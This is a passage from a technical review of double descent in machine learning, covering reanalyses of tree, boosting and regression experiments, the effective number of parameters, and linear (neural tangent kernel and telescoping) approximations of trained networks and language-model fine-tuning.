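Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the experiments with 10,000 MNIST images and varied one quantity at a time. When they fixed the number of trees and let each tree have more leaves, test error either followed a U shape or fell and levelled off. When they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, test error fell and levelled off. Neither curve had a second descent. Boosting gave the same result, with correction rounds in place of leaves and averaged models in place of trees.

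The double-descent curve appears only if one follows the first curve to its end and then switches to the second. Curth and colleagues confirmed this by switching earlier, letting a single tree grow to 50, 100, 200 or 500 leaves before adding more trees. The peak moved to wherever they switched, and an early enough switch removed it. Some of these models showed a second descent without ever fitting their training data exactly, so the interpolation threshold, which is just the point where a single tree can no longer grow, cannot be the cause here.

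Others have since reproduced the composite curve. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) reports it for trees and boosting on genomic and synthetic data, again increasing model size first within one learner and then through averaging. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) repeats the forest experiment on 10,000 digits, once with the real labels and once with every training label randomised. The peak was higher with random labels, and the error still dropped sharply when more trees were added to the first. Random labels contain nothing to learn about digits, so this drop cannot come from learning the task better. It probably occurs because a single tree makes extreme predictions that are wrong, and averaging many trees makes the predictions less extreme.

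Averaging can help even when every tree fits the training data exactly. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, show this with two training examples. Suppose one flat is small, on the ground floor and rents for 600 euros, and another is large, on the top floor and rents for 1,500. A tree can separate them by size or by floor, and the data give no reason to prefer either. For a large flat on the ground floor, the first tree predicts 1,500 euros and the second 600, so the forest predicts their average, 1,050. Both trees predict the training rents exactly, so the forest does too. It behaves like a one-nearest-neighbour method close to the training data and like a two-nearest-neighbour method where the trees disagree.

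Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, had already objected to counting the leaves or decision nodes of all trees together. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. When models are averaged, a standard bound on test error depends on their average complexity, so adding a tree of the same size does not make a forest more complex by this measure. They trained forests of 256 trees on five datasets and varied the maximum number of leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. The forests' error fell without rising again on four datasets, and the forests overfitted slightly on the fifth. Single trees overfitted in the classical way on four of the five datasets.

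Buschjäger and Morik's measure does not explain why forests predict better than trees. By their estimate, forests had higher Rademacher complexity than single trees on all but one dataset. They also trained a forest to imitate an overfitted tree, using slightly altered copies of the training data labelled by that tree. The forest did not overfit, but a single tree trained to imitate a good forest did. They concluded that the training algorithm matters more than the capacity of the model. Their average also stays constant as one adds fully grown trees, so the second descent becomes a vertical drop when error is plotted against it.

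### Minimum-norm regression as dimension reduction

Curth and colleagues argue that the minimum-norm solution introduces a second axis in regression with random features, even though the experimenter only adds features. They prove that, with $n$ training examples and more than $n$ features, this solution makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step uses only the training inputs to find $n$ weighted combinations of the features, called components. The second fits ordinary least squares to those components.

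In the earlier example with a single training case, all three inputs equal 1, the answer is 12, and the minimum-norm coefficients are 4, 4 and 4. A single training case gives one component, which we can take to be the sum of the inputs. This sum is 3 in the training case, so least squares gives it the coefficient 12/3 = 4. Both methods predict four times the sum of the inputs for any new case, but the regression on the component fits only one coefficient.

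The general proof uses the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the $n$ columns of $V$ are the directions along which the training inputs vary. The components of a new input $x$ are $b = V^\top x$, and the components of the training inputs form the square table $B = XV$. Since $X = BV^\top$, the minimum-norm prediction is

$$x^\top X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y = b^\top B^\top (BB^\top)^{-1} y = b^\top B^{-1}y,$$

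which is the least-squares prediction from the components. The directions in $V$ do not depend on the answers $y$, so the first step is unsupervised.

On this account, the number of fitted components grows with the number of features up to the threshold and then stays at $n$. A model with 60,000 features and 10,000 examples has 10,000 fitted components and 50,000 excess features, which only change what the components are. Curth and colleagues varied the two numbers separately using principal component regression, which keeps only the components along which the inputs vary most. Test error was U-shaped as they added components with the excess fixed, but it fell and levelled off as they added excess features with the number of components fixed.

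They could again move the peak by stopping at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 components and adding only excess features after that. They also alternated between adding components and adding excess features, going up to 5,000 components, adding 2,500 excess features, raising the components to 7,500, and so on. This produced a curve with several peaks, some beyond 10,000 features. The training error fell throughout.

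The proposition is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the experiments with trees do. In those experiments, Belkin and colleagues had to choose to stop growing one tree and start averaging several. In regression, a single rule covers every model size. It selects the smallest of the coefficient vectors with the lowest possible training error, as gradient descent from zero does. The threshold can validly be described as a switch between two mechanisms, but that switch follows from the rule rather than from a choice by the experimenter.

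To move the peak, Curth and colleagues also had to change the estimator. Stopping at 5,000 components when 10,000 are available discards the directions with the smallest singular values, which amplify noise. They note that principal component regression regularises much as ridge regression does. Linear regression theory therefore predicts the missing peak. They also measured the singular values and found that excess features raised the smallest ones substantially. Their "richer basis" and the usual explanation of the second descent therefore describe the same change in the table of inputs.

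### Smoothers and the effective number of parameters

Curth and colleagues then looked for one measure of complexity that would apply to all three methods. Each of them is a smoother, a method whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat f(x_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_0)\, y_i.$$

The weights $s_i(x_0)$ depend on the new input $x_0$. For the 60-square-metre flat in the earlier example, the first tree gave the three known rents the weights ½, ½ and 0, and the second gave them 0, 0 and 1. The forest averages these to ¼, ¼ and ½. In linear regression the weights can be negative or greater than 1. A tree's weights depend on the training labels as well as on $x_0$, because the labels determine where the tree splits.

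If the weights are fixed and each label contains independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x_0)^2$. A method that spreads its weight over many labels averages out their noise and has a small sum of squares. The effective number of parameters averages this sum over a chosen set of inputs $I_0$ and multiplies it by the number of training examples:

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{|I_0|}\sum_{j\in I_0}\lVert s(x_j)\rVert^2,$$

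where $|I_0|$ is the number of inputs in the set and $\lVert s(x_j)\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared weights at the input $x_j$. For the 60-square-metre flat alone, the two trees have 1.5 and 3 effective parameters, and the forest has 1.125. Averaging has produced a model that is simpler than either of its parts, although it has more leaves.

In the $k$-nearest-neighbour method, $k$ training examples have weight $1/k$ and the rest have weight zero. The squared weights sum to $k \times 1/k^2 = 1/k$ at every input, so the effective number of parameters, $p_{\text{eff}}$, is $n/k$. With 10,000 examples, it is 10,000 for one neighbour, 1,000 for ten, and 1 if the method always predicts the overall average. For other averaging methods, $n/p_{\text{eff}}$ can be read as the effective number of neighbours.

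Statisticians had long calculated the effective number of parameters on the training inputs, where it equals the ordinary parameter count for least squares with fewer parameters than examples. Curth and colleagues extended it to new inputs. This extension is essential because, beyond the interpolation threshold, minimum-norm regression reproduces each training label by giving it weight 1 and all others weight 0. The effective number on the training inputs therefore stays at $n$, however many features one adds. On new inputs, the weights can become more even as features are added, which lowers the effective number.

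The same reasoning may help explain why statisticians paid little attention to double descent. Much of the early theory measured prediction error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the outcomes. Models that fit the training data exactly all make the same predictions at those inputs, so their error by this measure is the same and no second descent can occur.

On new inputs, the effective number of parameters rose as trees gained leaves, boosted models gained rounds or regressions gained components. It fell as more trees or boosted models were averaged, or as regressions gained excess features. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the second descent folded back over the first part of the curve, producing U-shaped curves. They found the same with images of house numbers and small photographs.

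### Whether the new axis explains the second descent

The effective number of parameters is a property of a trained model, and in regression it is closely tied to the test error it is supposed to explain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The φ Curve* that for ridge regression it equals the variance part of the expected test error multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$. Plotting test error against the effective number of parameters therefore amounts to plotting the error against one of its own components. If high variance causes the double descent peak, the models at that peak must appear at the far right of this plot.

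The regression formula from the previous section shows how this works. With 100 examples, uncorrelated inputs, noise variance 1 and signal strength 5, it gives approximately these values:

| Parameters | Effective number on new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 900 | 9 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 4.6 |

Beyond the threshold, the effective number drops from 1,000 to 11, while the error falls and then rises slightly, so the error forms a U when plotted against the effective number. But the effective number alone does not determine the error. The models with 50 and 200 parameters both have an effective number of 100, yet one has three and a half times the excess error of the other. The measure ignores bias, as Wang and colleagues note, so it cannot distinguish between them. The plots by Curth and colleagues likewise contain a separate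 U for each number of trees or excess features, and the curves for larger ensembles lie lower.

Allerbo and Schön (2026) make a related objection in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. They distinguish a model's complexity, meaning what it could fit, from the complexity of the function it has learned. A flexible model can learn a simple function, so a measure calculated from the learned function may be a poor guide to the model's complexity. They add that the measure of Curth and colleagues is implicitly defined in terms of test error.

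Their alternative measure compares the features a model assigns to different inputs. If $k(x,x')$ is the similarity of two inputs, scaled so that every input has similarity 1 with itself, the complexity is $1 - E[k(x,x')^2]$. For a single tree, the similarity is 1 if two inputs share a leaf and 0 otherwise. If two inputs share a leaf in one of a forest's two trees, their similarity in the forest is ½, which squares to ¼, while the squares for the separate trees average ½. Averaging different trees therefore raises the complexity, as adding leaves does. The measure increases along both parts of the original axis, so the double descent in forests remains.

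The two groups therefore disagree about whether a forest is simpler or more complex than one of its trees. The two answers are compatible, because a forest can represent more functions than a tree but usually learns a smoother one. The data do not determine whether "complexity" should refer to the functions a model can represent or to the one it learns.

One result suggests that the effective number of parameters is more than a relabelling. Calculating it takes the trained model and the new inputs, but not their labels, so it can help to choose between models before their test error is known. Curth and colleagues trained single boosted models with six tree sizes and seven learning rates, and kept those that fitted the training data almost exactly within 500 rounds. Training error cannot rank these models, but the one with the lowest effective number on the test inputs also had the lowest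 test error. It did about as well as the best model that stopped short of an exact fit. Curth and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only boosting.

For trees, the measure reflects a real cause, since averaging spreads each prediction over more training labels. For regression, it shows that the second descent comes from falling variance, but the growth of the smallest singular values still explains why the variance falls.

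### Error against the size of the coefficients

Wang and colleagues replaced the parameter count with the sum of squared coefficients, which Belkin and colleagues had used to explain the second descent. They derived the expected value of this sum for ridge regression and random-feature models, and then how test error depends on it. Their derivation is an independent check on the reanalysis because it does not treat the models as smoothers or divide their parameters into two kinds.

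Double descent disappeared in their analysis of random features too, but the result was not a single U. As features are added up to the threshold, the error first falls and then rises with the norm of the coefficients. Both become very large at the threshold. Beyond it, they shrink together, and for the minimum-norm solution the relation is a straight line,

$$\text{excess error} = a \times \text{(sum of squared coefficients)} + c,$$

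where $a$ and $c$ depend on the number of examples and the task but not on the number of features. The curve returns along a different path from the one it took out, and Wang and colleagues named it after the Greek letter φ. The straight line makes the explanation by Belkin and colleagues precise for this model: every reduction in the norm brings a proportional reduction in error.

Two models on different sides of the threshold can have the same norm but different errors, so the norm does not determine the error by itself either. Of two such random-feature models, the one with more parameters has the lower error. Wang and colleagues' formula for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs instead gives a higher error above the threshold. With signal strength 5, noise variance 1 and a sum of squared coefficients of 6, the excess error is 1 below the threshold and about 3.9 above it. In that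 calculation the number of inputs is fixed and the number of examples varies, so the model above the threshold is fitted to less data.

They also examined degrees of freedom, an older measure of how many parameters a regularised regression can effectively fit. In their setting it keeps growing past the threshold as the dataset grows, so double descent persists. The same regression can produce double descent, a U-shaped curve or a φ-shaped curve, depending on which measure is on the horizontal axis. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity. The norm has the same practical drawback as the effective number of parameters, because an engineer learns it only after training but can set the number of features beforehand.

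### A peak in boosting without a switch

Curth and colleagues showed that a change of method produced the second descent in the original boosting experiment. Kanoh (2026), in *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, found that boosting can also show double descent without such a change.

Boosting software usually sorts each numerical input into a limited number of bins, and trees can split only at the boundaries between them. Kanoh varied the number of possible splits and kept the tree depth, learning rate and maximum number of rounds fixed. Most of his experiments predicted California house prices from eight inputs, with 1,000 training examples and trees at most two splits deep. In three widely used boosting programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, test error peaked at an intermediate number of possible splits and then fell again. A random forest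 improved steadily as the number of possible splits increased.

His explanation returns to linear regression. Every route from the top of a tree to a leaf is a yes-or-no feature, such as "more than four rooms and built after 1980", and a boosted model is a weighted sum of such features. More possible splits allow more features. With $C$ thresholds for each of the eight inputs and at most two questions per route, the features span no more than

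$$1 + 8C + 28C^2$$

dimensions, where 28 is the number of pairs of inputs. This bound passes 1,000, the number of training examples, at about six thresholds per input. The actual number of dimensions can be smaller, so Kanoh also computed a matrix of similarities between the training examples, based on how often random trees put them in the same leaf. In the region of the peak, its rank approached the number of examples and very small eigenvalues appeared. These play the same part as the small singular values in regression.

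If this is the cause, deeper trees should reach the peak with fewer possible splits, larger datasets should need more possible splits to reach it, and noisier labels should make it higher. The experiments supported all three predictions. The similarity matrix describes trees chosen at random, whereas ordinary boosting picks each tree to reduce the remaining errors, so the theory only approximates what the default software does. The peak does not depend on that approximation, and it shows that the reanalysis was right about the 2019 boosting curve but that its explanation does not extend to every double-descent curve in boosting.

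### Neural networks in the original experiments

Curth and colleagues deliberately excluded deep networks and made no claims about them. They said a natural next question is whether networks also have several entangled complexity axes, and suggested starting from the known links between random features and two-layer networks.

The 2019 neural network experiment explicitly varied only the width of a single hidden layer. With 4,000 digits and ten classes, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of classes), or roughly 50 hidden units. The training procedure also changed at this threshold. Below it, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the weights of a smaller trained one, so that training error would fall as the network grew. Above it, they started from random weights. When they used random weights throughout, the results varied more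 from run to run, but double descent was still visible, so the change in starting weights cannot be its only cause.

By the same count, fitting ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, would take about a billion parameters. Belkin and colleagues observed that many networks built for ImageNet were smaller than that and so belonged on the classical side of the curve. One cannot calculate the effective number of parameters for such a network directly, because its prediction is not in general a weighted sum of the training labels. One first has to approximate the network with a model whose prediction is such a sum.

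## Linear approximations of trained neural networks

Linearisation approximates a neural network with a formula that is linear in the weights, so linear regression can fit it. A single formula calculated at the start of training misses much of what an ordinary network learns. A sum of many formulas, one per training step, can match the network closely, but researchers can calculate it only from a completed training run. If training starts from a pretrained language model, a single formula is sometimes enough.

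### From a network to a kernel

A network with only two weights, $v$ and $w$, could predict the rent of a flat with floor area $x$ as $f(x) = v\,w\,x$. If the weights start at $v = 3$ and $w = 5$, the network initially predicts 15 euros per square metre. A small increase in $v$ then raises the predicted rent per square metre by about five times that increase, and a small increase in $w$ raises it by about three times that increase. The linear approximation adds these two effects to the initial prediction. If training moves the weights to 3.1 and 5.2, the approximation gives 15 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 16.1 euros, and the network gives 16.12. If training moves them to 4 and 7, the approximation gives 26 euros and the network gives 28.

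The same rule for any network is the first-order expansion around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the prediction at $x$. In the linear approximation, a network with a million weights becomes a regression with a million features. The features are the entries of the gradient, which can still depend on $x$ in a complicated way, and the coefficients are the changes in the weights from $\theta_0$.

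The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity between two inputs by the inner product of their gradients:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top \nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

In the two-weight network the gradient is $(5x, 3x)$, so the kernel is $34xx'$. This similarity determines how training on one example affects the prediction for another. A step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the linear model's prediction at $x$ by

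$$\eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big).$$

If the predicted rent of a 50-square-metre flat is too low, a training step that raises it also raises the prediction for a 100-square-metre flat by twice as much.

Trained until it fits the data exactly, the linear model arrives at kernel regression with this kernel:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network and $X$ the set of training inputs. This is the minimum-norm solution again, because the changes in the weights start at zero. Double descent and the analysis of benign overfitting therefore have counterparts here, with gradients in place of inputs. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can also predict the linear model's average test error on any target from the kernel and the distribution of the data. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, says that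 the most complete results on the test error of overparameterised models that fit their data exactly come from linearised models. It derives them without asking whether real networks stay close enough to their linear versions.

### Why very wide networks can become linear

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 and showed that the approximation becomes exact for certain infinitely wide networks. This happens because a wide network can change its output a lot while each weight changes very little. If a network's output is the sum of the contributions of $m$ hidden units divided by $\sqrt m$, and every weight moves by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a helpful direction, then each unit changes the output by about $1/m$, and all $m$ units together change it by about 1. With 10,000 hidden units, weights that start near 1 need to move by only about 0.01. The gradients barely change over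 such a short distance, so the kernel stays almost the same throughout training.

Researchers call this lazy training, and it involves no feature learning. It depends on how the output is scaled, as well as on width. If the output is divided by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, then by the same argument each weight must move by about 1, however wide the network is. The network's representations then change. Simon and colleagues report that researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

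The scale of the output has the same effect at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units is trained to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly changed. Choices that an engineer might make for other reasons therefore affect whether a linear model describes a network.

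### Gaps between linearised and real networks

Studies from 2020 to 2022 compared networks with their own linear versions and found large differences. One of them, *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), uses a model in which the answer depends on only a few directions of the input. Kernel methods do well if the inputs vary mainly along those directions. Adding noise to the inputs rapidly reduced the accuracy of kernel methods and linearised networks, but had less effect on a fully trained network. A fixed kernel includes the noise when it measures the similarity between inputs, while a network that learns features can give less weight to the noisy directions.

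Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that the performance gap between a network and its linear approximation also depends on the amount of training data. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained three networks to tell the groups apart: a plain network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the small convolutional network LeNet, and the larger ResNet18. Some of the networks clearly outperformed their linear approximations, but mostly on larger training sets. With few examples, the networks could fit the data while their weights stayed close to their starting values, so the gap was smaller.

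To measure how much the kernel changed during training, the group then calculated how much of the pattern of labels lay along its 50 strongest directions over 12,000 training images. This share rose from 26.0% to 63.6% in the plain network, from 25.8% to 83.0% in LeNet and from 22.7% to 96.7% in ResNet18. The networks with larger increases were also more accurate, with accuracies of 67.6% for the plain network, 75.0% for LeNet and 81.4% for ResNet18. Training had adapted the kernel to the task, which cannot happen in a linearised network.

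The change in a network's kernel during training can also make the network less accurate. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made artificial tasks by labelling the same images according to individual directions of the starting kernel. The linear models did better than the real networks on these tasks. On one task, ResNet18 fitted the training labels much faster than its linear version but was less accurate on new images. A linear model that used the trained network's kernel also fitted the labels quickly and was about as inaccurate as the network, so the change in the kernel accounts for both effects. Learning features helps on ordinary image tasks because of how those tasks are built, but it does not help on every task.

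The linear models and the networks largely agreed on which of these tasks were harder, even where their accuracies differed widely. A linear model may therefore rank tasks correctly by difficulty even when it cannot predict the network's accuracy on any of them. Part of the accuracy gap between ResNet18 and its linear model may arise because linearising the network disabled batch normalisation, a component that rescales activations during training.

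A gap in error between a neural network and its linear approximation at one dataset size could close with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested this by measuring how fast the error falls as data are added. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish synthetic pictures of dogs and horses, and fitted its error to a power law $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.307 for the real network, 0.213 for the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of an infinitely wide version and 0.185 for the NTK of the network at its actual width. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the error by 51%, 39% and 35%, so the real network's lead grows with the dataset.

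The result did not depend on a particular width or learning rate. Networks a quarter as wide and sixteen times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, and a tenfold lower learning rate gave 0.262. Vyas and colleagues also tested the kernel of a network trained on a fixed number of images. This kernel performed better than the initial kernel, but its error still fell more slowly with additional data than the real network's.

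One experiment used the scaling that makes infinitely wide networks lazy. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, the real network first improved as it grew wider, then got worse, with its error approaching that of the infinite-width kernel. This contradicts the rule that larger is better, but the result depends on the scaling, since other scalings preserve feature learning at any width. Simon and colleagues conclude that the lazy limit is probably the wrong one to study, and that theorists who use linearised networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

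### One linear approximation per training step

The error of a linear approximation grows with the distance the weights travel, so the approximation is more accurate over shorter steps. In the two-weight network, moving from 3 and 5 to 4 and 7 in a single expansion gave 26 euros instead of 28. If training covers the same distance in ten equal steps, each using the gradient at the point it has reached, each step underestimates the change in output by 0.02 euros, the product of the two small weight changes. The ten steps together give 27.8 euros.

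Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, apply this to whole training runs. Their telescoping model adds up one linear approximation per update:

$$\tilde f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla f_{t-1}(x)^\top(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$ and $f_t$ is the network with those weights. The gradients are recalculated at every step, so the kernel can change and the model includes the effects of feature learning. With plain gradient descent, the sum is a step-by-step version of the path-dependent kernel in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*.

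To test the approximation, Jeffares and colleagues trained a three-layer network of width 200 to distinguish the digits 3 and 5, using 1,000 MNIST images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. They compared its predictions on 1,000 test images with those of the telescoping model and of a single expansion around the starting weights. At small learning rates, the telescoping model's average error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than the single expansion's. Its test accuracy was visibly the same as the network's throughout training, whereas the single expansion's accuracy differed substantially in the later stages.

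The agreement between the linear approximation and the network depends on small updates. AdamW, a widely used training method that rescales the step for each weight, makes larger updates than plain gradient descent, so it needs a lower learning rate. In one later experiment, Jeffares and colleagues had to reduce the original learning rate tenfold, which also made the behaviour they wanted to study less extreme.

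The telescoping model describes a completed training run but cannot predict one, because calculating it requires every intermediate set of weights, which only training can produce. A close match with the network therefore does not show that the network behaves like any fixed linear model. The model is useful because it divides the final prediction into parts that researchers can measure.

### Effective parameters in neural networks

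With squared error, each update depends linearly on the training labels once the gradients are known. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$\tilde f_T(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ comes from the untrained network's predictions. The weights $s_i(x)$ are what Curth and colleagues needed to calculate the effective number of parameters, which is larger when a prediction relies heavily on a few labels. The weights also depend on the labels, because the labels influence the gradients along the way. As with trees, the effective number is therefore only an approximate guide to the variance caused by noise.

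Jeffares and colleagues used a linear approximation to examine double descent in networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 5,000 units, trained to distinguish cats from dogs in 1,000 small greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Test error showed the usual peak. The effective number of parameters on the training images kept rising with width, but the number on test images fell once the networks were past the interpolation threshold. Beyond that point, larger networks made smoother predictions for new images despite having more parameters. This result extends the finding for regression, trees and boosting to networks that learn their own features.

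The experiment with the digits 3 and 5 showed double descent only after the group randomised 20% of the labels, which supports the view that noise drives the peak. The second descent again coincided with a gap between the effective numbers of parameters on training and test images, though this does not prove that one causes the other.

The same gap appears in grokking, where a network performs well on test data only long after it has fitted its training data. Jeffares and colleagues repeated two published examples, a polynomial regression and an MNIST task. In both, the late improvement on test data coincided with a growing gap between the effective numbers of parameters on training and test data. Changes to the set-up that delayed the improvement also delayed the gap. Other researchers had attributed grokking in the MNIST task to shrinking weights, but this cannot explain the regression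 example, where the overall size of the weights grows late in training.

On the MNIST task, the unusually large starting weights caused most of the delay. They made the untrained network's predictions enormous, which training first had to undo. With ordinary starting weights, the network generalised to new digits after about 100 steps instead of 100,000, and it used far fewer effective parameters.

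### Why boosted trees cope better with unusual inputs

Gradient boosting also builds its prediction by adding corrections, and Jeffares and colleagues show that it has the same form as the telescoping model:

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i K_t(x,x_i)\,g_{it}.$$

Here $g_{it}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction for example $i$, which for squared error is the prediction minus the label. $K_t$ includes the learning rate. For a network, $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at step $t$. For boosted trees, if $x$ and $x_i$ share a leaf, $K_t(x,x_i)$ is inversely proportional to the number of training examples in that leaf, and otherwise it is zero.

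The two kernels behave differently far from the training data. A tree's similarities add up to the same total however unusual the new input is, whereas a network's have no upper limit. In the two-weight network, for example, a flat with five times the floor area has five times the similarity to every training flat. This difference may explain reports that boosted trees do particularly well against networks on tables with irregular inputs.

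To test this explanation, Jeffares and colleagues took four tabular datasets, three of them on house prices, and set aside the 10% of examples furthest from the centre. They trained a neural network and boosted trees on the rest, then tested both on sets with a growing share of these unusual examples. The boosted trees were more accurate even when the test set had no unusual examples, and their lead grew as the share increased. The largest values of the network's kernel also grew. But on one dataset they stayed well below the highest values seen in training, so extreme similarities are probably only part of the explanation. The trees' kernel also seems to suit tabular data better, even without unusual examples.

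### Averaging the weights of two networks

Averaging the weights of two trained networks sometimes gives a network that performs as well as either. This is surprising because predictions are not linear in the weights. In the two-weight network, the weights 1 and 15 give 15 euros per square metre, and so do 15 and 1, but their averages, 8 and 8, give 64. But if the gradients stop changing, the network is linear in its weights from then on. Averaging the weights is then equivalent to averaging the predictions, which usually does not make them less accurate.

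Jeffares and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20, a small image network. They copied it at various points during training, trained the two copies further on the data in different orders, and averaged their weights. Averaging stopped reducing accuracy at about the time the gradients became more stable. Pretraining the network on pictures of house numbers made averaging less harmful and stabilised most gradients earlier, but the gradients of the batch normalisation parameters changed more than without pretraining. Stable gradients are enough for weight averaging to work, provided that averaging the copies' predictions does no harm, but weight averaging also worked when some gradients were still changing.

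All these experiments used small networks because the method takes a lot of computation. It needs the gradient of the prediction for every training and test example at every step, and each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. In the experiment with cats and dogs, a run could last 300,000 steps and require up to 600 million gradients for a single network. One repetition across all widths took about 36 hours on average. Jeffares and colleagues say that the method probably requires too much computation for extremely large networks and datasets without further approximations.

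### Fine-tuning language models

A single expansion may work better for a network that has already been trained. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a new task, often with little data, so the weights may not have to move far. The starting kernel also contains the features learned in pretraining. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggested that a linear approximation taken late in training should suit new tasks that resemble the original one.

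*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The researchers used 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. In most experiments, they turned the task into a missing-word problem by adding a prompt such as "It was" and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible".

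Kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 16 examples per class, it classified 88.3% of one set of film reviews correctly, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. But when classifying questions by type, it was only 56.0% accurate, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

A kernel can solve a task even if fine-tuning works in some other way, so Malladi and colleagues also examined the fine-tuned models. They required the linear approximation to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel to change by less than a set amount. Eight tasks met all the criteria consistently. They chose these thresholds by hand, and a linear model could meet them while leaving half of the improvement unexplained. The extra tests matter for news classification, which the kernel solved even though the most accurate fine-tuning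 runs with the Adam training method used a larger learning rate and did not behave linearly.

Without a prompt, fine-tuning has to train a new output layer, and the kernel was up to 16 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning becomes linear in very wide networks if pretraining has already nearly solved the prompted task, because there is then little left to correct. They suggest that poorly designed prompts explain the kernel's failures. The prompt for sorting questions, for example, was just a colon. But this explanation fits badly with two tasks on whether one sentence follows from another, since the pretrained model did much better than chance on them and the kernel still did poorly.

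More data may also weaken the approximation. On five of the six sentence-pair tasks, fine-tuning with plain gradient descent outperformed the kernel by a wider margin with 64 examples per class than with 16. On one of these tasks, the margin grew from 7.9 to 11.8 percentage points. On the question-sorting task, however, it shrank from 24.3 to 15.4 points.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to make fine-tuning more linear by adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, where $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights. This is a ridge penalty that pulls the weights towards the pretrained model instead of towards zero. They derive a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can drift from its linear version, assuming squared error and gradients that change smoothly near the pretrained weights.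 Their main experiments again use RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. On film reviews, they obtained these results:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance moved by the weights | Difference from the linear model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

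With $\lambda = 10$, the weights moved 87% less than without a penalty, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the difference from the linear model fell by only 17%, and weaker penalties increased that difference. Keeping the weights close to their starting point therefore did much less to make the model linear than the paper's title suggests.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to predict fine-tuning accuracy from the kernel before training. They used only 32 training examples to calculate its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. When they tuned the same parts of the model on four datasets, accuracy was higher where the condition number was lower. Results ranged from a condition number of 2,320 and 73.3% accuracy on judging whether sentences are grammatical to 9.6 and 89.5% on one set of film reviews. The condition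 number was much less useful for deciding which layers to tune on a given dataset, where accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between choices. This resembles the earlier finding that linear models of image networks ranked tasks by difficulty but did not predict the accuracy on each.

Simon and colleagues cite Malladi's work and a 2025 paper by Ren and Sutherland as evidence that language models are fine-tuned in a nearly linear regime. The RoBERTa evidence supports this for some short classification tasks with suitable prompts. However, not every pretrained model is fine-tuned in this regime. Jeffares and colleagues cite work on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, whose gradients changed during fine-tuning.

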